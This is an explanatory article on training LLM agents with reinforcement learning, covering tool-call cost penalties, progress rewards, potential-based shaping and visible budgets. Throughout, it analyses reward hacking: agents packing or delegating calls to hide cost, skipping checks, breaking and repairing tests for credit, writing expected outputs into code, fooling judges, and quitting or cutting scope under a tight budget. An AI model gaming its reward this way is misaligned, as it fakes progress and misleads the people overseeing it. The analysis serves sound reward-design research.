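A rollout with an efficiency of 0.5 keeps half of its reward if every rollout in its group succeeds, but 94% if only 2 of 16 do. At least two rollouts in every group must answer without tools, so training can directly compare answers with and without them. On questions that required research, a 7B model's average fell from 2.87 tool calls under ordinary GRPO to 2.08, while its answers improved. On mathematics, though, the average was 0.96 calls before and 0.99 after, and the model still made about one call per problem on GSM8K. The method improved accuracy there but didn't teach the model to avoid using tools on easy problems.

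### Delaying the charge

A developer can train for correct answers first and add the penalty later. In the example above, a model that improves from a 30% to a 60% success rate before the penalty begins has an expected reward of 0.20 instead of −0.10, so it no longer gains by quitting. But if the penalty begins at the same time for every task, the model will then gain by quitting the tasks it still solves less than 40% of the time.

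When training Metis, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba apply an efficiency score only in groups with at least two correct rollouts, so they don't have to set a fixed time to introduce it. Few groups qualify early in training, so accuracy dominates. As the model improves, the score applies to more tasks. Tasks that the model rarely solves stay exempt, so waste on them isn't penalized.

### Separate scores for accuracy and cost

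Metis's separate accuracy and efficiency scores also keep a small penalty from becoming the whole update, because the training program gives the accuracy update a weight of 1 and the efficiency update a weight of only 0.15. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct, half with no calls and half with three. The accuracy advantages are all zero, and the efficiency advantages are +1 and −1. The weight reduces the efficiency advantages to +0.15 and −0.15, so the model still learns to prefer fewer calls, but more slowly than it learns to prefer right answers.

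The weight still needs tuning. Yan and colleagues compared four settings:

| Weight on efficiency | V* Bench | HRBench8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

The paper attributes the lower scores at 0.20 to the agent avoiding tools it needed. The pattern is the same on all four benchmarks, but the differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs. Even at 0.20, the model did better on three of the four benchmarks than it did without an efficiency score. Separate scores still leave an incentive to guess, because a correct answer scores highest when the agent makes no tool calls.

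*AdaTIR* limits the efficiency advantage to slightly less than the size of the accuracy advantage. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a correct rollout therefore keeps a positive advantage however many calls it makes. If all the answers are correct, the accuracy advantage is zero and the limit falls to 0.0001. The limit kept training stable past the point where the ordinary penalty had failed, but it nearly removes the penalty on the easiest problems, where extra calls are most likely to be useless. The low call count on GSM8K suggests that the model learned from the mixed groups to make fewer calls and did the same on easy problems.

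### Charging for missing evidence

CARE-PO penalizes missing evidence, so the agent gains less by skipping research. It also gives partial credit for evidence found in failed runs, so the agent has a reason to start searching even when it is unlikely to finish.

The formula checks whether the evidence appeared in a tool's output, not whether the agent used it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents that learn to make tool calls to earn the reward, without basing their reasoning on the results. Their calls become narrow or repetitive. CARE-PO's penalty for each call discourages unnecessary calls, but an agent could still retrieve a required page, ignore it and answer from memory. The method also needs a list of the required evidence for every training task, which is hard to produce for open-ended work.

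### Adding a known good run to the group

Ye and colleagues add a recorded successful run to each group of eight rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts make no tool calls and fail, so each scores 0. The recorded run solved the task with 10 calls on a budget of 4, which gives it a reward of about 0.55. Its advantage is +2.83 and each failure's is −0.35, so training moves the model back towards using tools. Without the recorded run, all eight advantages would be zero.

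The recorded run is usually longer than the model's own successful runs and scores below the group's average. When it does, training ignores its negative advantage, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the example. But this also means the run can't discourage lucky guesses. If all eight rollouts guess correctly without making any calls, each gets a reward of 1, the recorded run gets 0.55, and nothing pushes the model to do the research.

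An experiment by Li and Shi suggests why examples may be necessary after a collapse. Their agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped either step, the change failed without an error message. The agent never read the access file on its own, so methods based only on rewards had nothing to reinforce, and all ended with zero success. After a single demonstration, the agent solved new versions of the task perfectly. An agent that has completely stopped calling tools similarly leaves reward-based training with no tool calls to reinforce.

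The remedy requires a recorded success for every training task, and it's unclear how much these recorded successes contributed to CARE-PO's stability. Ye and colleagues compared their whole method with OTC-PO but didn't report a version without the recorded runs. The fixed budget or the penalty for missing evidence may have been enough to prevent the collapse.

### Gaming the cost count

The remedies above rely on fewer calls meaning lower costs, but an agent might learn to make fewer calls while the real cost stays the same or rises.

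An agent can reduce a per-call penalty by packing several actions into one call. If the penalty is 0.02 per call, putting ten shell commands into a single call reduces the total from 0.20 to 0.02. Abdelaziz and colleagues count calls instead of steps, so three tool calls in the same step count as three. But they would still count a script that performs a hundred searches as one call. The claim that agents would learn to exploit this is inferred from the formulas, not measured.

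Packing can also save money. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) combines common sequences of actions into single tools. This reduced model calls by 5.6% to 11.9% on two benchmarks and costs by 4.2% to 15%. But the model can't react to a result in the middle of the sequence. If the second of ten commands fails, the remaining eight may run on the wrong files. A developer can tell a real saving from a trick by measuring the total bill and the success rate as well as the number of calls.

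An agent can also replace a counted tool call with uncounted reasoning. *AdaTIR* compared the causes of failures in models trained with and without its penalty, excluding problems that both got wrong. On AIME problems, the share of failures caused by not using a tool rose from 8.1% to 26.5% with the penalty. In one case, the model tried to work out by hand which positions in a token game were winning, made a mistake at three tokens and never ran code to check. The share caused by misleading tool output fell from 57.7% to 38.2%. Because these figures are shares of failures, they don't show that the model failed more often.

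There is less evidence that the extra reasoning cancels the savings, and in two experiments tokens fell along with calls. With its low-effort tag, CARE-PO's 9B model generated 45% fewer tokens on GAIA and processed 67% less context than the untrained model. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims against figures and tables, tested its reward with and without an efficiency term based on OTC-PO. The term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and response length from 2,760 to 1,362 tokens, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points.

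An agent can also hide calls by delegating work to sub-agents. If the penalty counts only the main agent's calls, an agent that makes 12 calls itself loses 0.24 points, while one that delegates the whole job in a single call loses 0.02. This is also an inference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a bonus for parallel work leads a main agent to start sub-agents that do nothing useful. The developers of Kimi K2.5 counter this by rewarding finished work and reducing the bonus to zero over training. The equivalent safeguard for a cost penalty is to count the calls of all agents.

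Finally, an agent can save calls by skipping checks. On one GAIA question, the 27B CARE-PO model used three calls with the low-effort tag and seven with the high-effort tag, and the four extra calls were all checks. It answered correctly both times, so the checks made no difference. But a check that catches an error in one out of a hundred runs raises the expected reward by only 0.01, so an agent penalized 0.02 per call would learn to skip it. If the error could delete a customer's data, the developer would still want the check. They would have to include that loss in the training reward or require the check with a separate rule, such as Li and Shi's penalty for editing code without testing it.

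## Why does rewarding progress invite gaming?

A cost penalty can make an agent more efficient, but it can't help the agent learn a task it always fails. An outcome reward can't either, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. Developers therefore add progress rewards, which give credit for completing part of a task. But an agent can sometimes collect this credit faster by undoing and redoing its work than by finishing the task.

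### Why developers want progress rewards

If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* rollouts in a group fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that with eight rollouts this chance is 66% at a 5% success rate and 92% at 1%. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts doubles the compute, but at a 5% success rate, 44% of groups still fail entirely and provide nothing to learn from.

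Developers can also discard the failed groups and sample new ones. Li and Shi tried this with DAPO on the chained file operations described earlier. DAPO generated 5.6 times as many rollouts as it used. The model still learned nothing in 54% of training iterations, compared with 65% under ordinary GRPO. When they instead gave credit for verified steps towards the goal and penalized rule-breaking, the share of iterations with no learning fell to 8%.

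Progress rewards can greatly affect what a model learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Its success rate rose to 10.2% when they rewarded only the right answer, and to 92.2% when they gave partial credit for five steps of the solution. They trained and tested on the same problem and knew its correct steps in advance, so the result shows what a progress reward can do under ideal conditions.

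In the same experiment, Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model that had first learned to avoid the right answer. Its average progress reward rose to about 0.6, but it didn't solve the problem once in 128 attempts.

### Breaking a test in order to repair it

Suppose the developer of the auth.ts agent adds 0.1 to the reward whenever a test starts to pass, and deducts nothing when a test breaks. Finishing the task earns 1. An agent that fixes the three failing tests and submits its work gets 1.3. An agent that breaks and repairs the same test every two steps gets 0.1 per repair, or 2.5 over 50 steps, without finishing the task.

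The agent earns the most reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing tests and then finishing the task. If it fixes the three tests in three steps, breaks and repairs one of them 23 times, and submits at step 50, it gets 0.3 + 2.3 + 1 = 3.6. Raising the reward for finishing would therefore ensure that the agent finishes eventually, but the agent would still waste 46 steps first.

A step penalty is a poor remedy, because it would have to be at least 0.05 per step to cancel the 0.1 reward from each two-step cycle. At that rate, an agent that needs 20 steps to finish the task without cycling would lose all of the 1-point reward for finishing.

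An agent can learn to game a progress reward without planning to. Coding agents often break a test by accident and then fix it. A rollout where this happens scores higher than one where it doesn't, so training makes these breakages more common.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, when they trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, earning a reward during half of each circle.

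### Paying for the change in a score

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state of the task a score, known as its potential, and pays the agent the change in that score at each step:

payment = potential after the step − potential before it

If the potential is 0.1 for each passing test, repairing a test earns 0.1 and breaking it costs 0.1, so the cycle earns nothing. The same holds for any cycle, however long. Writing Φ₀ for the potential at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the potential after each of three steps, the payments add up to:

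(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each middle potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If an agent returns to its starting state, Φ₃ = Φ₀ and the total is 0. On the bicycle, riding away from the goal would subtract exactly as much reward as riding towards it had added.

Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (slightly below 1) for each step of delay. The reward for progress then becomes γ × potential after − potential before, and the terms cancel in the same way.

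Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under certain conditions, including some on how the run ends, such rewards don't change which policies are best, even if the potential is inaccurate. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's estimate of progress as the potential and point out that bad estimates can slow learning but can't make a bad policy optimal. In their test on a three-state task, the best policy stayed the same even when misleading scores were 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward.

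### What happens when the run ends

The potential at the end of a rollout can favour one policy over another, unlike the potential at the start, which is the same for every rollout of a task. This matters when a cap ends runs early.

Suppose a task has ten failing tests, each worth 0.1 in potential once it passes, and finishing the task adds 1. An agent near the step cap has nine tests passing. Fixing the tenth requires a rewrite that has a 30% chance of working and leaves only four tests passing if it fails. If the agent leaves the code alone, it keeps 0.9. If it tries the rewrite, it can expect 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. The agent does better by waiting for the cap, even though waiting has no chance of completing the task.

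Setting the potential to zero when the run ends, however it ends, fixes this. The last progress reward then subtracts any credit the agent still holds, in this case 0.9. Waiting is now worth 0 and the rewrite 0.3, the same as with the outcome reward alone. This also removes the gain from an inflated score. Otherwise, an agent that reached 0.9 by writing the expected test outputs into the code would keep that credit when the harness cut it off.

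*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) gives the proof for runs with a fixed maximum length, provided the final potential is zero. Hounwanou and colleagues' proof doesn't need this condition because it assumes an endless, discounted run, in which the discounted final potential shrinks to zero. After 50 steps with γ = 0.99, about 60% of the final potential would remain, and without discounting, all of it would.

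The leftover term appears in the paper's own check. With a potential of 1 in every state, shaping should lower the value of the best policy from 0.9 to −0.1, but the paper reports 0.71 because the run ended after two steps, when 0.81 of the final potential remained. The leftover term didn't change the best policy in that small example, but it did in the example with ten tests.

Setting the final potential to zero has a serious drawback under GRPO if each rollout gets a single total, because all failed rollouts then get the same total again. Hu and colleagues keep the final potential for this reason. Li and Shi note that developers can use the theorem to identify safe signals, but that it offers little help in finding useful ones.

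### Why a step cost shouldn't be refunded

The same arithmetic applies to a step penalty. A penalty of 0.01 per step is equivalent to a potential that falls by 0.01 each step. After 40 steps the potential is −0.40, and setting it to zero at the end would give the agent 0.40. The total reward for a success would then be 1 whether it took 10 steps or 40, so the penalty would not affect which policy is best.

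Developers leave out the refund so that the penalty has an effect. The successful runs then score 0.60 and 0.90, which gives the agent a reason to be quick. But the objective is now success minus the step penalty instead of success alone, which is also why giving up can become the best policy. Potential-based shaping can't discourage extra steps this way because it is designed to leave the objective unchanged.

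### Paying for calls instead of results

Some rewards give credit for an action that tends to help, such as checking an answer, without measuring whether it helped. Yi and Song prove that such a bonus can change which policy is best. For example, if each check earns 0.05, an agent with a finished answer earns more by rechecking it until it reaches the cap. Yi and Song train their own system only on the quality of the final result, so that checks become more common only if they appear in better runs.

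A bonus for tool use can still help early in training. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Without a bonus, the model's early programs failed because of missing imports or undefined variables, and it soon stopped using code. With a constant bonus for tool calls, it learned to use the interpreter but then made so many calls that it ran out of context before giving an answer, and accuracy fell. The team solved this by gradually reducing the bonus during training.

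In the most extreme case, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (*One Policy Is Enough*, 2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on chemistry questions that require a sequence of tool calls, such as looking up a compound's identifier and then its molecular weight. Each question came with a list of the correct calls. One version of the reward measured recall, the share of these calls that the agent made with the right arguments, and deducted nothing for other calls.

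After 100 training steps, the agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.15. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it used up its call budget without giving an answer. (The paper gives this budget as 16 calls and doesn't explain how the average could be higher.) The reward didn't depend on the final answer, so the agent lost nothing by continuing to make calls, and any further call might match something on the list.

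Dariani and colleagues fixed the problem by adding precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the list. They combined the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that makes 18 calls, including all three correct ones, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.17, so its F1 is 0.29. An agent that makes only the three correct calls has an F1 of 1. With this reward, the average number of calls fell to 3.06, and every episode ended with an answer.

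The change reduced the share of required tools that the agent called from 98% to 90%, and the reward still didn't measure success. The agent answered 60% of the questions correctly, up from 54% before training, while a model trained instead on worked examples reached 65.5%. Those examples ended with a complete answer, so that model also learned how to report its results.

### Are mistakes easier to check than progress?

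Li and Shi argue that developers should spend less effort on rewarding progress and more on penalising mistakes. A program can easily detect that an agent deleted a database or overwrote a file it had never read. But to detect whether the agent is getting closer to a solution, the program may need access to much of that solution.

They make an exception for tasks where a program can measure partial progress and the agent sometimes achieves it. Theorem proving in Lean is one of these. Lean keeps a list of the goals that remain to be proved, and in one of their examples it shrinks from three to two, one and then none. Li and Shi paid the agent for every drop in this number, as well as for a complete proof, and trained models of two sizes on algebra problems:

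| Model and reward | Iterations to 90% success | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, progress and outcome | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4B, outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30B, progress and outcome | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B, outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30B, outcome only, more stable training method | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

The averages leave out the runs that broke down. The other runs ended at about 97% to 100% success with either reward, so on these problems the progress reward made training faster and more reliable without raising the final success rate. The repeated runs are important because in an earlier test with one run of each kind, the progress reward seemed to make training 2.4 times as fast, but the result reversed when Li and Shi ran the test again.

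The reward, as described, gives credit for each drop in the number of goals but doesn't penalize a rise. In principle, an agent could earn credit by adding easy goals and then proving them, much like breaking a test in order to repair it. The high success rates suggest that this didn't hinder the agent.

On software repair, the progress reward was useless. The natural measure is the share of failing tests that now pass, but two-thirds of the 48 bugs Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so the share was the same as the outcome. On the remaining bugs, none of the 156 rollouts by a 30B model made a failing test pass. Li and Shi recommend running the untrained model a few times first and adding a progress reward only if its attempts get different scores.

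### A progress score built from a known solution

Hu and colleagues get around the difficulty of measuring progress by building tasks backwards from a solution. Their collection, TEV-Gym, has 1,170 tasks in areas such as data engineering, security and mathematics. For a task about a shop's records, the process works like this:

1. A program generates a complete and correct set of customers, products and transactions, which the agent never sees.
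2. It lays out the stages of the work and which stages depend on others.
3. It writes the data to ordinary files and damages them in recorded ways, for example by duplicating or deleting entries.
4. The agent receives the damaged files and has to build a clean database from them.

The program has the correct result of every stage, so a scorer can compare the agent's files with it after each turn. The progress score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of the scores for each part of the work. A part can't score higher than the parts it depends on. If the agent's sales table is 40% correct, a perfect-looking summary of sales gets at most 40% of its credit.

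The reward is 1 for passing the final check, plus 0.25 times the final progress score. A successful run earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. With this smaller weight, the agent that had nine of ten tests passing would attempt the rewrite, because it is now worth 0.45 and waiting is worth 0.23.

Because Hu and colleagues keep the final potential, their reward can still favour a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and its failures are on average 90% complete, while another succeeds 20% of the time and its failures are on average 10% complete. The first has an average reward of 0.33 and the second 0.27. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

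In a group where every rollout fails, the progress score is the whole reward, so any flaw in it directly shapes what the model learns. Hu and colleagues therefore test each task before using it:

- They try 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files, copying the input or searching for the hidden answers. All of them must score 0.
- The score must rise to 1 as a known solution proceeds and fall when something destroys completed work.
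- The progress scorer and the final check share no code, so a bug in one doesn't automatically affect the other.
- Two separately written solutions must produce identical files. If they don't, the task description is probably ambiguous, and the task is left out.

These tests are much stricter than those for most progress rewards, but they cover only the tricks that the developers thought of. They also try those tricks only on the untouched starting files, whereas an agent in training might find a trick that works on a half-finished task.

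To see how much the progress reward contributed, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in three ways and tested it on 18 long tasks from another benchmark, with five attempts at each:

| Reward in training | Average score | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome, plus the progress score itself at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome, plus the change in the progress score | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |

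The untrained model also scored 0.25 and solved one task, so training on outcomes alone produced no measurable improvement. Using the current score as the reward at every turn rewards an agent repeatedly for the same work. More rollouts with this reward ran out of context before the agent submitted anything, the failure that potential-based shaping should prevent. But the models trained with the two progress rewards had the same average score and differed by only one solved task, so this is weak evidence that the choice between the rewards affects success.

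A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved three tasks before training with the full method and five after. The baseline is the untrained model, so the improvement includes the effects of both practising on the new tasks and the progress reward.

TEV-Gym qualifies Li and Shi's claim. A program can verify progress when the developer created the problem and kept the solution. But for a bug that nobody has fixed yet, there is no correct intermediate state to compare with, though a destructive command is still easy to recognise.

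### One-time credit, capped credit and learned judges

Developers who don't use potential-based shaping can limit progress rewards more simply, by rewarding each goal only once or capping the total credit per run. The table compares these methods on the earlier example, where the agent gets 0.1 for each repaired test and 1 for finishing. In the last column, the agent repairs three failing tests one after another, but each repair breaks the test repaired before it.

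| Progress reward | Fixes all three tests and submits | Breaks and repairs one test for 50 steps | Repairs three tests in turn, breaking the last one each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Each test pays once | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total credit capped at 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change in potential, final potential kept | 1.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in potential, final potential set to zero | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

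Rewarding progress only once stops the loop, but the agent keeps credit for work it later destroys. In the last column, it gets as much progress credit as an agent that fixed everything, although only one of the three tests passes at the end.

Capping the progress reward below the reward for finishing ensures that no failed run outscores a success, but an agent can still game the reward up to the cap. An agent that breaks and repairs a test twice before submitting earns 1.5 instead of 1.3, and if the whole group succeeds, GRPO magnifies the difference. The chemistry reward also had a maximum, which an agent reached by matching every call on the list, but it still failed because extra calls weren't penalized.

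In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine one-time credit with a penalty for repeats. They trained a model that answers questions about images by cropping them or searching the web. Each training question has a list of the evidence it requires. The model earns credit for the first call that pursues each item, and loses points for further calls for the same item and for calls that match no item. It earns separate credit if its reasoning after a call contains the information it needed. This credit is meant to keep a retry worthwhile when the first search fails.

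With the full reward, the model made 1.55 calls per question and scored 59.4% on the search benchmarks. When Long and colleagues removed both the credit for finding information and the penalty for repeats, it made 5.36 calls and scored 34.6%. Each goal still earned credit only once in that version, so one-time credit wasn't enough to keep calls down. The penalty for repeats seems to have reduced redundant calls, which made up 13.5% of all calls without it and 1.0% with it.

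Long and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a tool call pursued the right evidence. An agent may learn to mislead such a judge, as with the test reruns in *Lean4AgenticRL*. In an audit of 100 cases, human reviewers agreed with the judge's answer scores and tool-call labels 97% of the time. The audit doesn't show how often the judge would be wrong about agents that had learned to exploit its mistakes.

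Li and Shi found that a judge can be good at spotting failures and still fail as a training reward. They had a 4B model assess its own runs on the airline customer service benchmark, and it identified failed runs better than a set of written rules did (F1 of 0.63 versus 0.23). But when they trained the model on these assessments, its average task reward fell from 0.01 to 0.00, while training on the outcome alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

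Long and colleagues gave their judge an easier task. The judge was a separate model that didn't change during training, and it compared each call with a written list of evidence instead of evaluating the run unaided. Keeping the judge fixed isn't enough. Li and Shi froze the judge of rule violations described earlier, and it still failed as a reward. They attribute the failure to false alarms, which made up about 6% of the violations it reported. The written list may therefore matter more, but someone has to work out in advance what evidence each question needs.

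Li and Shi also tested a reward that credits progress only if the agent eventually completes the proof, so the agent gains nothing from progress that doesn't lead to one. This was the most consistent of the five signals in their theorem-proving comparison. But it gives no reward when every rollout in a group fails, which is the case where developers wanted a progress reward.

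## What happens when an agent can see its budget or its score?

Besides rewarding progress in training, a developer can show the agent its remaining budget or a progress score while it works. The harness keeps count of the budget, for example "17 of 50 calls left", and the agent can change this count only by making calls. A progress score, such as "2 of 3 tests pass" or "essay quality: 8 out of 10", estimates the quality of the work, and the agent may be able to raise it without improving the work.

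An agent can't inflate its remaining budget, but it can react badly to the number, for example by rushing or giving up.

### Why the time left matters

When a task has a deadline, the best action can depend on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. In a ten-step game, jumping immediately scores 1 − 9 = −8 points, never jumping scores 0, and jumping on the tenth step scores 1. Without a clock, the agent can't tell the tenth step from the first, so its best fixed choice is never to jump.

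Another of their examples is closer to what an LLM agent faces. A car is stuck in a queue and has to reach an exit before time runs out. On each turn, waiting moves it forward one place 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a crash that ends the game. Suppose the exit is one place away and the car stays where it is in the other 10% of attempts to overtake. With one turn left, the agent should overtake, because 80% is better than 50%. With two turns left, it should wait first, because that gives a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% for overtaking first. A coding agent has a similar choice between a careful repair and a quick patch, and the better option depends on how many steps remain.

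Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the input of agents learning 19 simulated control tasks, and several of the agents learned better and more reliably. One agent, which controlled a hopping robot, learned to throw the robot forward just before time ran out. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the run had continued.

The robot's leap makes sense only if the run really ends at the limit. Pardo and colleagues distinguish limits that are part of the task from limits that developers add only for convenience, such as restarting a simulation every 200 steps to give the agent more varied practice. When the limit is only for convenience, they train the agent to act as if the task will continue. A hopping robot trained this way in 200-step runs learned to keep going for at least a million steps.

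Reaching a spending cap may end an LLM agent's work for good. Filling the context window usually doesn't, because the harness can summarise the history and let the agent continue. An agent that treats the context limit as a spending cap will hurry unnecessarily.

An LLM agent has a partial clock because it can count the steps in its history. But the history doesn't contain the cap unless someone adds it, and summarising may remove steps the agent would need to count. The theory also assumes that the agent learns to use the clock well. Experiments are needed to test whether existing language models do this.

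### A budget display for search agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a display called Budget Tracker, mainly on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. After each tool result, the harness adds a short note with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The first prompt also tells the agent how to adjust its work:

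| Budget left | Searches at a time | Pages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries | Up to 2 or 3 |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 |
| 10% to 30% | 1 narrow query | At most 1 |
| Under 10% | One search or page in total, and only if essential | |

Three models each had a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. The tracker raised every model's accuracy on all three sets of questions, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but accuracy improved in all nine comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance.

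The next table compares smaller limits for the same model on BrowseComp. The limit applies separately to searches and page visits.

| Limit | Shown to the agent? | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

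An agent with a visible limit of 10 searches was about as accurate as one with a hidden limit of 100, and it used 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. The savings were smaller than the difference in limits because the agent with the hidden limit used only 14 searches on average. It stopped when it judged that it had an answer or was stuck, regardless of how many searches it had left.

The agent with the tracker also opened more pages per search (13 for every 100 searches, compared with 10 for the agent with the hidden limit of 100). Search results contain only short excerpts, so some questions can't be answered without reading a page.

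The largest gain came on coding tasks. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a cap of 50 tool calls. It fixed 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, and averaged almost the same number of calls (46.0 and 45.7). Averages so close to the cap mean that many runs ended at or near it, so much of the gain probably came from agents submitting a patch before they were cut off. With a cap of 70 calls, the gain was smaller, from 63.0% to 70.0%.

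The tracker doesn't always reduce the number of calls. On a customer service benchmark with a limit of 10 calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer calls with the tracker (5.4 instead of 6.3) and completed more tasks (55.5% instead of 47.8%). With a limit of 50, it made slightly more calls (6.8 instead of 6.6), and its success rate rose from 59.0% to 63.2%.

These experiments don't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the advice. An agent told to "search broadly first, then narrow down" might do better without seeing any numbers, but Liu and colleagues don't report a version with only the advice or only the count.

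### Using the budget to plan and check

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system around the same display, called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling). It works like this:

1. The agent divides the clues in the question into those that can produce candidate answers and those that are only good for checking a candidate.
2. It keeps a checklist of steps, marks each as pending, done, failed or partly done, and records what each step used. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
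3. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt compares the answer with every condition in the question.
4. If all the conditions hold, the system saves the answer. If some are uncertain and enough budget remains, the agent continues. If the approach looks hopeless, the agent starts again with a summary of what went wrong.
5. When the budget for either tool runs out, a language model chooses among the saved answers.

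With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. But it used 87 searches and 14 page visits per question, and the cost per question rose from 9.9 cents to about $1.10. Much of the improvement comes from doing more work, because the system keeps starting new attempts until a budget runs out.

A version of BATS that stopped at the first answer to pass the check scored 18.7%. Without the planning and checking prompts, it scored 14.6%, the same as Budget Tracker alone. The budget display therefore accounts for a small part of BATS's gain, and the rest comes from planning, checking and further attempts.

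BATS was more cost-effective than repeating the whole search and taking a majority vote. On a Chinese version of BrowseComp, BATS with early stopping reached about 37% accuracy for $0.23 per question, while majority voting cost more than $0.50 for a similar result.

### When stating a budget made things worse

Ye and colleagues found no benefit from telling an agent its budget. For Budget-Prompt, one of the baselines they compared with CARE-PO, they stated a call budget in the prompt of an untrained Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on GAIA. Its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%, and its calls per question rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50.

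The description of Budget-Prompt mentions only a stated budget, without Budget Tracker's running count or its advice for different budget levels. An agent told at the start that it has ten calls has to keep count itself, over a history that may contain thousands of words of search results. Ye and colleagues' standard prompt already asked every agent to use tools economically, so the stated budget may have added pressure without much guidance.

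The models differ too. Liu and colleagues used large commercial models, which may be better at adjusting a plan to a number in the prompt. Another of Ye and colleagues' tests suggests that this matters. They gave the untrained 9B model the effort tags from CARE-PO, which are short instructions to prefer fewer calls or to allow extra ones:

| Model and tag | Success rate | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
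| Untrained, no tag | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| Untrained, low effort | 37.0% | 7.01 |
| Untrained, high effort | 40.6% | 7.77 |
| Trained with CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| Trained with CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |

The low-effort tag reduced the untrained model's calls by 1.25 and its success rate by 3.2 points. After training, the model with the same tag made less than half the original number of calls, with almost no loss of success. The tag is an instruction to make fewer calls, but it doesn't specify which calls are useless, and the untrained model evidently couldn't identify them well enough itself.

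Neither paper compares a fixed statement with a running count on the same model, so the cause of the opposite results is uncertain. A budget prompt may lower a small model's accuracy without saving anything, so developers should test it before relying on it.

### Models that rush near a limit

Anthropic offers a countdown for many of its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, through the task budgets described earlier. It recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then setting the initial budget near the 99th percentile of that usage. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens.

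Setting the budget too low can stop the agent from doing the job. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic warned that Claude may decline a task, cut its scope sharply or stop with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. A cost penalty can cause similar inaction in training, but here a number in the prompt is enough to cause it.

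A wrong count can also make an agent finish early. Suppose a harness resends the full history with each request and also subtracts the tokens used so far from the budget it sends. Anthropic's server counts the history as well, so the countdown falls too quickly and the agent stops with budget left.

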